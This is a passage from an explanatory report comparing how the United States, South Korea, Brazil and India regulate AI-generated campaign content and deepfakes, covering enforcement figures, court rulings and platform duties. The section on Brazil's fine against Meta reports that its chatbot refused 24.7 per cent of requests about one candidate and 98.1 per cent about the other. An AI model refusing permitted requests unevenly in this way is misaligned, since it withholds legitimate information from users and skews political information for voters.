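| Mayor | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The increases for the two state chambers and the US House were statistically significant, but some of the rise may reflect where the elections took place, because different places vote in different years. Only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, and the US House figure for that year covers six special elections. Incumbents' scores were about 20 per cent lower than their challengers', after allowing for party, funding and other differences.

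The researchers found only one campaign website that disclosed its use of AI-generated material. They also checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images the detector had flagged, and none carried a notice from the candidate or the platform.

This doesn't mean that 505 candidates or posts broke the law, because most of the state laws cover only deceptive content and the researchers did not judge whether the images were deceptive. Some of the images may not have been AI-generated. In a test on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labelled AI-generated, the detector disagreed with that study's labels on about 22 per cent. The published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real images. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the campaign images, because it flagged only 6.1 per cent of them in total, but mistakes could still account for much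 of that figure.

The study compared the change in candidates' scores after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in other states, adjusting for party, funding, incumbency and a few other differences. Across all offices, candidates covered by a law scored 0.018 lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.059 lower to 0.023 higher, so the true difference could be zero. State and municipal candidates showed no clear difference either. Federal candidates covered by a law scored 0.035 lower, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.064 lower.

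The researchers warn that these differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The result for federal candidates is especially doubtful. The drop of 0.035 is more than half the average US House campaign's 2024 score of 0.062, and it would be surprising if laws aimed at deceptive deepfakes had cut ordinary AI-assisted text and images by that much. There are also very few federal candidates to compare before and after a law, because almost all of them ran in 2024, with only six from 2023 and 12 from 2025.

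A simpler comparison in the same study gave the opposite result. Candidates' scores were about 6 per cent higher in states with disclosure laws, and about 15 per cent higher in states with prohibitions, than in states without a law. Legislators may have been more likely to act where campaigns already used a lot of AI.

Another problem is that the study's list dates AB 2839 to 1 January 2024, more than eight months before Newsom signed it. California's candidates therefore seem to count as covered by the law in November 2024, although Mendez had already blocked most of it by then.

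The finding of no overall association is equally weak evidence that the laws failed. The laws mostly target faked words or actions by candidates, but the study's scores include AI-assisted biographies and policy pages, which nearly all of the laws permit. The study also left out video because analyzing it would have taken too much computing power, so its scores would not have changed even if a state's law had stopped every deepfake video of a candidate.

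## South Korea's 90-day ban on election deepfakes

South Korea's rule is broader than the American bans on deceptive deepfakes. For the 90 days before a vote, nobody may campaign with realistic AI-generated sound, pictures or video, even if it is harmless and labelled. The National Assembly passed the ban in December 2023, and it took effect 72 days before the general election of 10 April 2024. Since then, the National Election Commission (NEC) has flagged more than 20,000 posts as illegal deepfakes. Police sent only 29 people to prosecutors over the 2025 and 2026 elections.

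### From "AI Yoon" to a ban

In the 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative People Power Party used an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol. "AI Yoon" gave cheeky answers to questions and became popular with voters in their 20s and 30s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The NEC let campaigns use deepfake videos in that year's elections if they labelled the videos and kept out falsehoods and defamation, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보.

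Attitudes changed around the local elections of 1 June 2022, when some of the party's candidates made fake videos in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to endorse them. The NEC could do little about the videos because the election law set no penalty.

The Assembly's special committee on political reform took up the subject in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label, and discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Then Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were too hard to define in law and too easy to abuse. Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* describes sharp disagreement before a subcommittee unanimously approved a compromise, with labels in normal times and a ban for the last 90 days. The lawmakers had looked at California's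 60-day rule, but they took the 90-day figure from a Korean rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work before a general election.

| Date | Step | Days from 25 January 2022 | Days before the 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2022 | AI Yoon gives a speech at an event in Jeonju | 0 | 806 |
| 1 June 2022 | Local elections, with fake endorsements by Yoon | 127 | 679 |
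| 5 December 2023 | Special committee passes the ban | 679 | 127 |
| 20 December 2023 | National Assembly passes the ban | 694 | 112 |
| 29 January 2024 | Ban takes effect | 734 | 72 |
| 10 April 2024 | General election | 806 | 0 |

The subcommittee prepared its own text, so the committee's first discussions are a better starting point for timing the law than any one member's bill. The Assembly adopted the ban at most 49 days after those discussions began. Most of the delay came earlier. The ban was adopted 567 days after the 2022 local elections, and the committee did not start work on it for at least the first 518 days.

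The committee's version of the law would have applied from 11 January 2024, exactly 90 days before the vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned*. Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* gives 29 January as the date the law took effect, so it did not cover the first 18 days of the 90-day window.

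### What the law covers

The ban, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, covers anyone who makes, edits, distributes, shows or posts deepfakes for campaigning. The penalty under Article 255 is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $6,800 to $34,000), according to an April 2025 NEC notice quoted by 한국법률일보.

The NEC explains the ban's scope in *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), its casebook on election law for the June 2026 local elections. The ban covers sound, images and video that are produced by AI and hard to tell from reality. Retouching a photograph by hand in Photoshop doesn't count, but using the program's AI features can. Text isn't covered, even in a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. A cartoon character that speaks in a candidate's real voice may count if viewers could mistake the scene for something that happened.

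The NEC does not consider whether a careful or well-informed viewer could spot the fake, and labeling it does not make it legal. The definition doesn't require a real person to appear, so an invented crowd at a rally could be illegal too.

The ban applies only to campaigning. Legislators may use deepfakes in reports on their own work, parties may use them in their ordinary activities, and anyone may use them in a neutral appeal to vote. But the NEC treats an AI video as campaigning if a supporter makes it to publicise a legislator's achievements.

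Before the 90-day ban begins, Article 82-8 allows campaigners to use deepfakes if they label them. They must delete these deepfakes from the internet before the ban starts, which in 2026 was on 5 March. Spreading false information about a candidate is a separate offence under Article 250, with or without a label. Before the ban starts, the punishment for that offence is heavier if the label is missing.

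The March 2026 casebook describes the same 90-day ban and labelling requirement that the Assembly adopted in 2023, so the main provisions had not changed by then.

### Deletion requests and criminal complaints

The Korea Times (2024) reported that the NEC identified 129 violations in the first 19 days of the ban, from 29 January to 16 February 2024.

For the presidential election of 3 June 2025, the NEC set up special response teams on 9 April, 55 days before the vote. Two days later, it met with the country's main web portals. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, the NEC made clear that any video that might mislead voters would be illegal. AI profile pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli were popular that April, and the NEC warned ordinary users that they could face punishment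 for campaigning with AI images.

In December 2025, the NEC created a 440-member team to deal with false information and defamation in the 2026 local elections. The NEC also uses Aegis, a detection program that the National Forensic Service developed with an electronics research institute. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on the program because they can't recognise many deepfake videos by eye. They also have trouble finding material in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app.

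The NEC usually responds to an illegal post by asking the platform to delete it. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before the local elections, it had made 8,832 such requests. It had also issued 32 warnings, asked for one investigation and filed two criminal complaints, or about one formal step for every 250 deletion requests.

Reports disagree about which case was the first enforcement:

- In May 2025, the NEC filed what Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* calls its first complaint over deepfake campaigning. It accused three people of offences that included posting pictures of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times and making ten YouTube videos with AI-generated newsreaders.
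- In December 2025, a local election commission fined two people 5 million won each, or about $3,400. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) treats this as the first case.
- On 9 February 2026, the NEC reported Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, to the police. He had posted a fake news report in which an AI-generated presenter announced that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district. Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first report to the police under the deepfake provisions, while OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) describes Park as the first candidate reported.

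The three accounts are mostly consistent if one describes the first criminal complaint, another the first fines, and the third the first case against a candidate. The fines were probably for missing labels, because they were half the minimum for breaking the ban and were imposed by an election commission rather than a court. Park's video appeared before the 90-day window opened, so his case concerned false information rather than the ban.

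Later cases may be more serious. In late May 2026, police were investigating allegations that a campaign for governor of Gyeongnam province had made deepfake videos to defame an opponent, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation in South Korea's Gyeongnam Governor* (2026). Police suspected that public officials had taken part.

### What the figures count

| Election | Posts the NEC treated as deepfake violations | People police investigated | People police sent to prosecutors |
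|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, general | 388 | | |
| June 2025, presidential | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| June 2026, local | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The 2025 and 2026 post counts come from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The 2024 figure is the NEC's total of 10,898 for the elections of 2022 to 2025 minus the 2025 count, because there was no ban to enforce in 2022. The police figures come from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

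The first column counts posts, not separate fakes or offenders, so one picture shared by 35 people can count as 35 cases. A post can count without deceiving anyone or harming a candidate, so the totals include both malicious forgeries and tributes from fans. The totals can't be compared with the Wesleyan Media Project's count of American ads, which covers only paid advertising.

The number of cases rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025, and some of that increase was almost certainly because people made more deepfakes. By the 2025 campaign, anyone could make a realistic campaign deepfake in under two minutes with public tools, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election*. A presidential race also gives deepfake makers a few famous targets, whereas a general election has hundreds of local contests. But the NEC's special teams and its strict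 reading of the law would have raised the count even if the number of deepfakes had stayed the same.

Monitoring grew between 2025 and 2026. The 440-member team was new, and Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, reported that the government would use a new detection model for the June vote. Deletion requests, however, seem to have risen only slightly. The NEC made about 212 a day between 20 and 27 May, and at that rate the total would have reached about 11,800 by election day, 12 per cent more than in 2025. More monitoring therefore doesn't necessarily produce a much higher count, so it is a little more likely that the jump in 2025 reflected more deepfakes. This evidence is weak because local and presidential elections differ so much.

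Police investigated more than three times as many people in 2026 as in 2025. However, the 2026 election was the first in which police alone investigated election crimes, and their caseload for all election crimes was twice that of the 2022 local elections.

### Free speech, parody and fans

On 1 October 2025 the digital rights group Open Net Korea asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. Its statement, *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), objects that the law applies regardless of whether the content is true, whether the person shown agreed to it and whether it is labelled. The ban could therefore cover parody, reconstructions of proven events that nobody filmed, and voters who campaign behind a virtual persona because they fear reprisals.

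The ban applies even to deepfakes that support the person they depict. AI Yoon had the support of Yoon's own party, but it would be illegal today in the last 90 days of a campaign. In May 2026, an AI picture of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a party leader and parliamentary candidate, carrying his shopping through a market spread online. Cho's campaign denied making it. If a supporter made it to help him, the ban would cover it, although the picture seems to do little harm.

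Open Net Korea also argues that existing law is enough, because the NEC had said before the ban that the offence of spreading false information could cover deepfakes. The fake endorsements of 2022 weaken this argument, since the NEC had too little power to act on them. But the NEC's standard already required labels and prohibited falsehoods that year, so a penalty for breaking it might have been enough, without also banning deepfakes that complied with it.

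Jang's argument about definitions is the main reply, but a practical one is that officials can act faster under the ban. To use the offence of spreading false information, they have to establish that a claim is false, which can take longer than the time left in a campaign. Under the ban, they only have to decide that a post is realistic, AI-generated and meant for campaigning. Labels are a weak alternative if voters don't notice them, as reports from the United States suggest. Acting quickly means the NEC also removes harmless posts, and its totals don't show how many.

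Supporters often complain to the NEC, asking why it interferes with posts they made as fans. Some politicians add that AI cuts the cost of campaigning and that policing every supporter's post is unrealistic. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects the standards to become clearer as court rulings accumulate over several elections. Those rulings will accumulate slowly if the police refer only three people to prosecutors after a presidential election.

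### Light penalties and slow platforms

Violators can face seven years in prison, but most violations end with a deletion request. The deadline for prosecuting most offences in the June 2026 elections passed on 3 December. Prosecutors had charged 1,947 people by then (윤, 2026, *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*), but that total does not show how many cases involved deepfakes.

Light punishment may be reasonable when the offender is a supporter using a phone. A candidate can suffer even without a conviction. Park Seong-jin withdrew from his race two weeks after the NEC reported him, though Korea JoongAng Daily doesn't give his reason.

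Slow deletion is a bigger problem. Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party legislator, obtained NEC data on about 251,000 illegal election posts from the four national votes between 2022 and 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post and foreign ones took 13.6 days. X had left 10.3 per cent of the posts online, Facebook and Instagram 9.5 per cent, and YouTube 7 per cent.

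Only about 4 per cent of those posts were deepfakes, and most of the others broke rules on publishing opinion polls, so these averages may not hold for deepfakes. But the official campaign period for the 2026 local elections lasted 13 days. At the average speed of a foreign platform, a deepfake posted on the first morning would still have been online when the polls opened. Jung wants a law to make global platforms follow Korean election rules more strictly.

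## Brazil's electoral court and its 2024 rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned campaign deepfakes on 27 February 2024, 222 days before that year's municipal elections. The ban covers the whole campaign, unlike South Korea's 90-day ban, and applies even if the deepfake is labeled or the person shown consents. In September 2026, a month before a presidential election, the court narrowed the ban to realistic fakes in campaign advertising.

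### A court with a deadline

The TSE heads a separate system of courts that organises elections, supervises campaigns and settles electoral disputes. The Electoral Code and the Elections Law of 1997 allow it to write detailed campaign rules, called resolutions. Under its *Resolução nº 23.735, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), the TSE tries violations in presidential elections, regional courts try those in state and congressional elections, and local electoral judges try those in municipal elections.

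Article 105 of the Elections Law gives the court until 5 March of an election year to issue its rules. The court must hold a public hearing first, and it may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law doesn't contain.

| Step | 2024 municipal elections | 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | January | 3–5 February |
| Court adopts the rules | 27 February | 2 March |
| Legal deadline | 5 March | 5 March |
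| First round of voting | 6 October | 4 October |
| Days from adoption to first round | 222 | 216 |

The hearing dates come from *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note by the Brazilian law school IDP, and from the free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026).

This calendar explains most of the court's speed. The judges had to revise the campaign rules anyway, so nobody had to petition or persuade them to put AI on the agenda. They could also amend an existing resolution on campaign advertising, from 2019. Congress had not regulated AI, and MundoCoop presents the court's action as a response to that.

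No petition or single incident prompted the 2024 rules, so the release of a tool is the most useful starting point for measuring the court's response time. The court adopted the rules about 13 months after ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service.

A fixed calendar can also cause delay. Brazil votes every two years, so if a new kind of tool appears in April of an election year, the next scheduled revision is almost two years away. Luma's Dream Machine, for example, came out less than four months after the court adopted the 2024 rules. The court largely avoided this problem because it defined deepfakes by what they show, not by the software that makes them.

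### What the 2024 resolution covers

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads plainly false or misleadingly presented facts and could damage the election. It also bans the use of deepfakes to help or harm a candidate. Its definition covers synthetic sound and video that invent, swap or change somebody's likeness or voice, whether that person is alive, dead or fictional. A video like the one in which Indonesia's Golkar party recreated the late president Suharto would therefore be illegal in Brazil.

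The deepfake ban does not cover still pictures. Campaigns may use AI-generated pictures and other permitted synthetic media if they disclose that the content is artificial and which technology they used. The notice must come at the start of an audio message and appear as a watermark on a picture. Videos need both, and printed material needs a notice on every page. Campaigns don't have to label logos, improvements to image or sound quality, or common montages that show a candidate beside a political ally as if they had posed together.

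Campaigns may also use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters, again with a notice, but may not use them to impersonate the candidate or any other real person.

The resolution treats a breach of either ban as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media. A candidate can lose the right to run for it or, if already elected, lose the office. Judges can also impose the fines already in the Elections Law, which range from R$5,000 to R$30,000 (roughly $900 to $5,500 in 2024) and are small for a well-funded campaign.

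Platforms must act against serious falsehoods about the electoral process without waiting for a court order. Those that don't immediately remove unlabelled AI content during the election period share legal responsibility for it. In each election year, platforms must also assess how their services affect the integrity of the vote. Those that sell political advertising must keep a searchable public archive of the ads. Google stopped accepting political ads in Brazil in May 2024.

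A judge can give a platform less than 24 hours to remove a falsehood about the voting system, the electoral process or the electoral courts. In these cases, local judges must follow the TSE's earlier rulings on identical or substantially similar content. They do not have this duty when the case involves an ordinary deepfake of a candidate for mayor.

### Enforcement and disagreement in 2024

Researchers at IDP's election observatory and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent increase in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. If the increase is measured against 2024, at most about 72 of the decisions came from that year.

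This is a small number for a country that elected mayors in more than 5,500 municipalities, but local judges handled municipal cases first, and a search of published decisions could easily miss rulings that nobody appealed. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly platforms removed deepfakes that year, so the 24-hour provision shows only how fast a judge could require them to act.

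Judges disagreed about what the ban covered. In Ceará, a regional court lifted a fine on a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza who had posted an AI-altered video on TikTok. The TSE restored the fine and called the offence "objective", roughly meaning that using a deepfake is enough, whatever the intention or effect. A regional court in Maranhão allowed a crude satirical deepfake, reasoning that the video did not ask people to vote against anyone, clearly insult its target or spread a known falsehood.

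The text of the ban supports the TSE's reading in the Fortaleza case, because the ban has no exception for satire and does not require a deepfake to be false or convincing. The Maranhão court's approach protects more political humour, but it requires a judge to assess tone and harm in every case.

### New rules for 2026

The court began revising its rules on 15 December 2025, when its president, Cármen Lúcia, put Justice Nunes Marques in charge of the work. It adopted the new text 77 days later, after receiving 326 suggestions on campaign advertising. All seven judges approved it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

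The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) kept the 2024 bans and added restrictions aimed at last-minute fakes. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. Justice Dias Toffoli called this period a "technological silence", according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026).

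Other changes put more of the work on platforms and AI companies:

- AI services may not rank candidates, recommend them or say how to vote, even when a user asks.
- Once a platform knows that a court has ordered a post removed, it must also remove copies of it without waiting for another order.
- Platforms must give the court a compliance plan with deadlines and measurable targets.

A judge may also require the person accused of misusing AI to prove that the content is lawful, if manipulation would be too hard for the accuser to prove. The accused then has to explain how they used AI and show that the information is true. This is reasonable for a campaign that has its original video files, but much harder on a voter who shares a genuine recording from an anonymous source. The rule might therefore benefit a politician who falsely calls a recording a deepfake.

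In August 2026 the court also reached an agreement with the developer ElevenLabs to create a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and election officials, as the TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced. The list could stop some fakes before anyone hears them, but only those made with ElevenLabs' tools.

### The AI version of Jair Bolsonaro

On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party showed an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro at the convention that nominated his son Flávio for president. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. In the video, his likeness asked the party to welcome his son with open arms.

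Correio Braziliense (2026) noted that the court's rules banned such deepfakes even with the person's permission. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers replied that the party had told the audience about the AI and put a watermark on the video. They called the figure a "technological doll" and said it had not asked for votes, according to Mac Cord and Souza (2026).

Under the ban, it mattered whether the video was campaigning, but the label should not have mattered. The convention took place before the official campaign, and the case also concerned whether the party had started campaigning too early. Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court and Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, were on opposing sides of the dispute, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026). On 11 August, the TSE's judges were still planning a closed meeting to agree on criteria for AI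 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026).

The court ruled on 1 September, 38 days after the convention and 33 days before the first round. It voted four to three to reject an urgent request by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's party federation against the video. Under the new standard, as described in Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban applies only to campaign advertising. Streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into illegal early campaigning.

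Reports differ on which vote was 5–2. Meio News reports that count for the vote to limit the ban to campaign advertising, while AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports it for the vote on the definition.

The realism requirement brings Brazil's definition closer to South Korea's and makes crude satire like that in the Maranhão case easier to defend. Limiting the ban to advertising is harder to reconcile with the 2024 resolution, which had extended the deepfake rules to political content outside the campaign period. It also leaves parties room to use deepfakes at conventions, and clips from these can reach millions of voters afterwards.

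More than 50 pending cases depended on the ruling, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved videos that simulated political endorsements and reports of nonexistent opinion polls. The court had adopted its ban two and a half years earlier, but campaigns learned how it defined "deepfake" only about a month before the vote.

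### Lawsuits and the fine for Meta

By 1 October 2026, electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital advertising, compared with about 3,400 by the same point in 2022. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, calculates that their share of all election cases rose from 4.1 to 11.4 per cent. These figures imply that the total number of election cases hardly changed. Most of the 2026 cases concerned irregular online advertising, and the count does not identify which ones involved AI.

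After the first round, Nunes Marques said that reports of disinformation had fallen (Senado Notícias, *TSE destaca normalidade no 1º turno e redução das denúncias de desinformação*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in lawsuits, because campaigns have lawyers and tactical reasons to sue, while ordinary voters are more likely to send in a report. But *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (Melo, 2026) describes monitoring that found irregular political ads and recommendations online on election day. Some scam ads imitated the TSE and told people they could vote over the internet.

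The clearest test of the platform rules was a case that Lula's coalition brought against Meta, accusing it of restricting Lula's content and favouring Flávio Bolsonaro. During the campaign the court gave Meta 17 orders, including orders to check the labels on 1,204 posts, fix its system for labelling synthetic media and treat both candidates equally in its chatbot, Meta AI.

The TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) found that Meta had checked the posts but had not proved that it had fixed the labelling system. Meta's data showed that, before corrections, its chatbot refused 24.7 per cent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 per cent about the other. The company never filed a progress report due within 48 hours and submitted its full report only after the runoff.

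On 10 November, 16 days after the runoff, the court fined Meta R$7.5 million (more than $1 million) for late and incomplete compliance. It charged R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six. The decision was unanimous, according to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (Richter, 2026). The judges did not find that Meta had meant to help either candidate. Their procedure is designed for quick decisions and allows no expert examination, so they had to rely largely on Meta's own account of its systems.

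### Who checks the court

The main objection to these arrangements is that the same judges write the rules, interpret them and punish people who break them. In the United States, challengers could ask an independent court to block California's law. In Brazil, the Supreme Court can review the TSE's decisions, but three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court.

Critics also argue that decisions about political speech belong to Congress. Two days after the court adopted the 2024 rules, an anonymous X user complained in a correction, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that the court had again disrupted the legislative debate. The user argued that the problem was how people used deepfakes, not the technology. An anonymous note carries little authority, but this point is a fair criticism of a ban that covers harmless and authorised fakes. Article 105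 strengthens the objection because it bars the court from restricting rights when it writes rules.

The court's best defence is that the same article provides for it to issue rules before each election, and that Congress had left AI unregulated. The court also consults the public, and the TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) sets out the draft 2024 rules, the suggestions received and the responses side by side. When he presented the 2026 rules, Nunes Marques denied that they were meant to threaten or punish candidates. He argued that they allowed more freedom for "real world" campaigning, such as handing out leaflets in public squares, and set firm limits online, where algorithms and manipulation can distort debate.

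Consultation does not settle how judges will interpret the rules, though. Six of the seven judges who decided the Bolsonaro case had approved the 2026 rules in March. The seventh, Toffoli, sat in place of Cármen Lúcia, who had drafted the 2024 ban, and he voted with the majority of four. Nobody knows how she would have voted, but the substitution may have decided whether the video was legal.

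## India's advisories and later binding rules

India had no binding rule on deepfakes when its 2024 general election began. The government relied on advisories, which are official instructions without the force of law. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to ask permission before releasing under-tested AI models, but dropped the demand 14 days later. On 6 May, 17 days after voting had started, the Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes. Binding rules took effect in February 2026, in time for five assembly elections that spring.

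| Date | Step | Legal form | Days from 1 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | IT ministry reminds platforms of their duties on deepfakes | Advisory | −66 |
| 1 March 2024 | Ministry demands permission for under-tested AI models | Advisory | 0 |
| 15 March 2024 | Ministry drops the demand | Advisory | 14 |
| 19 April 2024 | Voting begins | | 49 |
| 6 May 2024 | Election Commission tells parties to remove deepfakes within three hours | Advisory | 66 |
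| 16 January 2025 | Commission tells parties to label AI content | Advisory | 321 |
| 24 October 2025 | Commission sets the size of the label | Advisory | 602 |
| 10 February 2026 | Ministry adopts rules on synthetic media | Binding rules | 711 |
| 20 February 2026 | Rules take effect | Binding rules | 721 |

### Fourteen days in March

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which oversees online platforms, told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still under testing. Every chatbot at the time made mistakes, so this requirement could have covered all of them. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) also told platforms to keep AI from threatening elections and to embed in synthetic media a permanent marker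 that could help trace its origin. Platforms had to comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days.

*Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) traces the advisory to an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot, not to a deepfake. A journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

Startup founders objected strongly. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. MeitY replaced it on 15 March, the day before the reports were due. The new version dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a report but kept the labelling requirement, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. The ministry reportedly sent it to only eight large platforms, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on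 Deployment of AI Models*.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan 2024) treats the reversal as a sign of agility. It was quick, about as quick as the federal court order blocking California's AB 2839. But MeitY could issue and reverse the advisory easily because advisories need no consultation. Asking a few startups beforehand would probably have revealed the same complaints.

### What an advisory can compel

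Advisories are not binding under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Any force they have comes mostly from Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Unlike Section 230 in the United States, this "safe harbour" applies only if the platform takes the precautions listed in the government's IT Rules of 2021.

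The government warned in an answer to Parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that platforms that failed to follow its December 2023 advisory would be breaking those rules. This was plausible, because the December advisory mostly repeated duties already in the rules. But the rules did not mention permission for AI models, so a company that released one without asking would probably have kept its safe harbour.

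ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva believes the platforms that complied did so to manage risk. A foreign company with staff and many users in India has good reason to avoid antagonizing a ministry, even when it would win in court.

### A directive after voting had begun

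The constitution gives the Election Commission of India control over national and state elections, and courts have read this power broadly where statutes are silent. The commission could therefore arguably have written rules like Brazil's. Instead, it relied on existing law when it issued a directive to parties on 6 May 2024. The directive required parties to stop posting deepfakes and other misinformation, remove any such post within three hours of learning about it, and warn the person responsible (Election Commission of India, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024).

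The Election Commission of India acted quickly after a formal request. A delegation from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had asked for urgent measures against deepfakes a week before the commission set a three-hour deadline for removing fake content, according to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, whose ministry had issued the March advisories, led the delegation. The Delhi High Court had also told the commission to consider a complaint about deepfakes.

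The response was slower when measured from the time the fakes spread. Fake videos in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to endorse a party spread in April, up to five weeks before the directive. India votes in stages, and two of the seven were over when the directive was issued on 6 May, so it covered the remaining 26 days of the voting period.

The Arunachal Times reported on 6 May that the best-known fakes, videos of Home Minister Amit Shah, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and the two actors, had already come down and that criminal complaints had followed.

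Police also made arrests over the video of Shah, and did not need a rule on AI to do so. The video was probably not a deepfake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a genuine speech by a senior minister about quotas for disadvantaged groups, which somebody had cut to reverse its meaning.

The commission does not seem to have punished any party under its directive. The only consequence it specified was a warning from the party to the person responsible.

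### The voice clones that parties wanted

The commission left parties free to use AI tools, and a ban would have been a substantial loss for them. In January 2024 the DMK, which then governed Tamil Nadu, released an AI-generated speech by its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. A rival party circulated a message in the cloned voice of its late leader, J. Jayalalithaa.

Darapaneni and colleagues report that several campaigns used cloning and lip-sync software to deliver a candidate's speech in languages the candidate doesn't speak. This is useful in a country whose constitution lists 22 languages. Consultants also sold messages in a politician's cloned voice, personalised for individual voters. A voice clone cost tens of thousands of rupees, or a few hundred dollars.

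By one estimate, Indian parties spent more than $50 million on AI material in 2024, over a thousand times the Wesleyan Media Project's figure for American ads that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but Indian parties took up the technology earlier.

Brazil's ban would have covered the Karunanidhi speech and probably the translated speeches. The commission next chose a disclosure rule, which would let parties keep using both.

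### Labels, first advised and then required

In January 2025 the commission told parties to label campaign material that AI had generated or altered. That October, shortly before an assembly election in Bihar, it issued an advisory specifying how. A label such as "AI-Generated" must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area of a picture or video, or take up the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. The post must also identify who is responsible for it. The advisory applies to all elections until further notice, but it sets no penalty for leaving out the label.

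MeitY proposed the same 10 per cent standard in draft rules that month. The final rules, an amendment to the IT Rules adopted on 10 February 2026, require only a "prominent" label. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, notes that this wording allows for technical and creative differences. The change also leaves India's exact standard in an advisory, while the binding standard is open to interpretation.

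The rules cover audio, images and video that a computer has made or altered to look authentic, except for routine edits and accessibility features. Platforms must label this material and embed a permanent marker of its origin. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. The law therefore relies partly on companies' own labelling systems.

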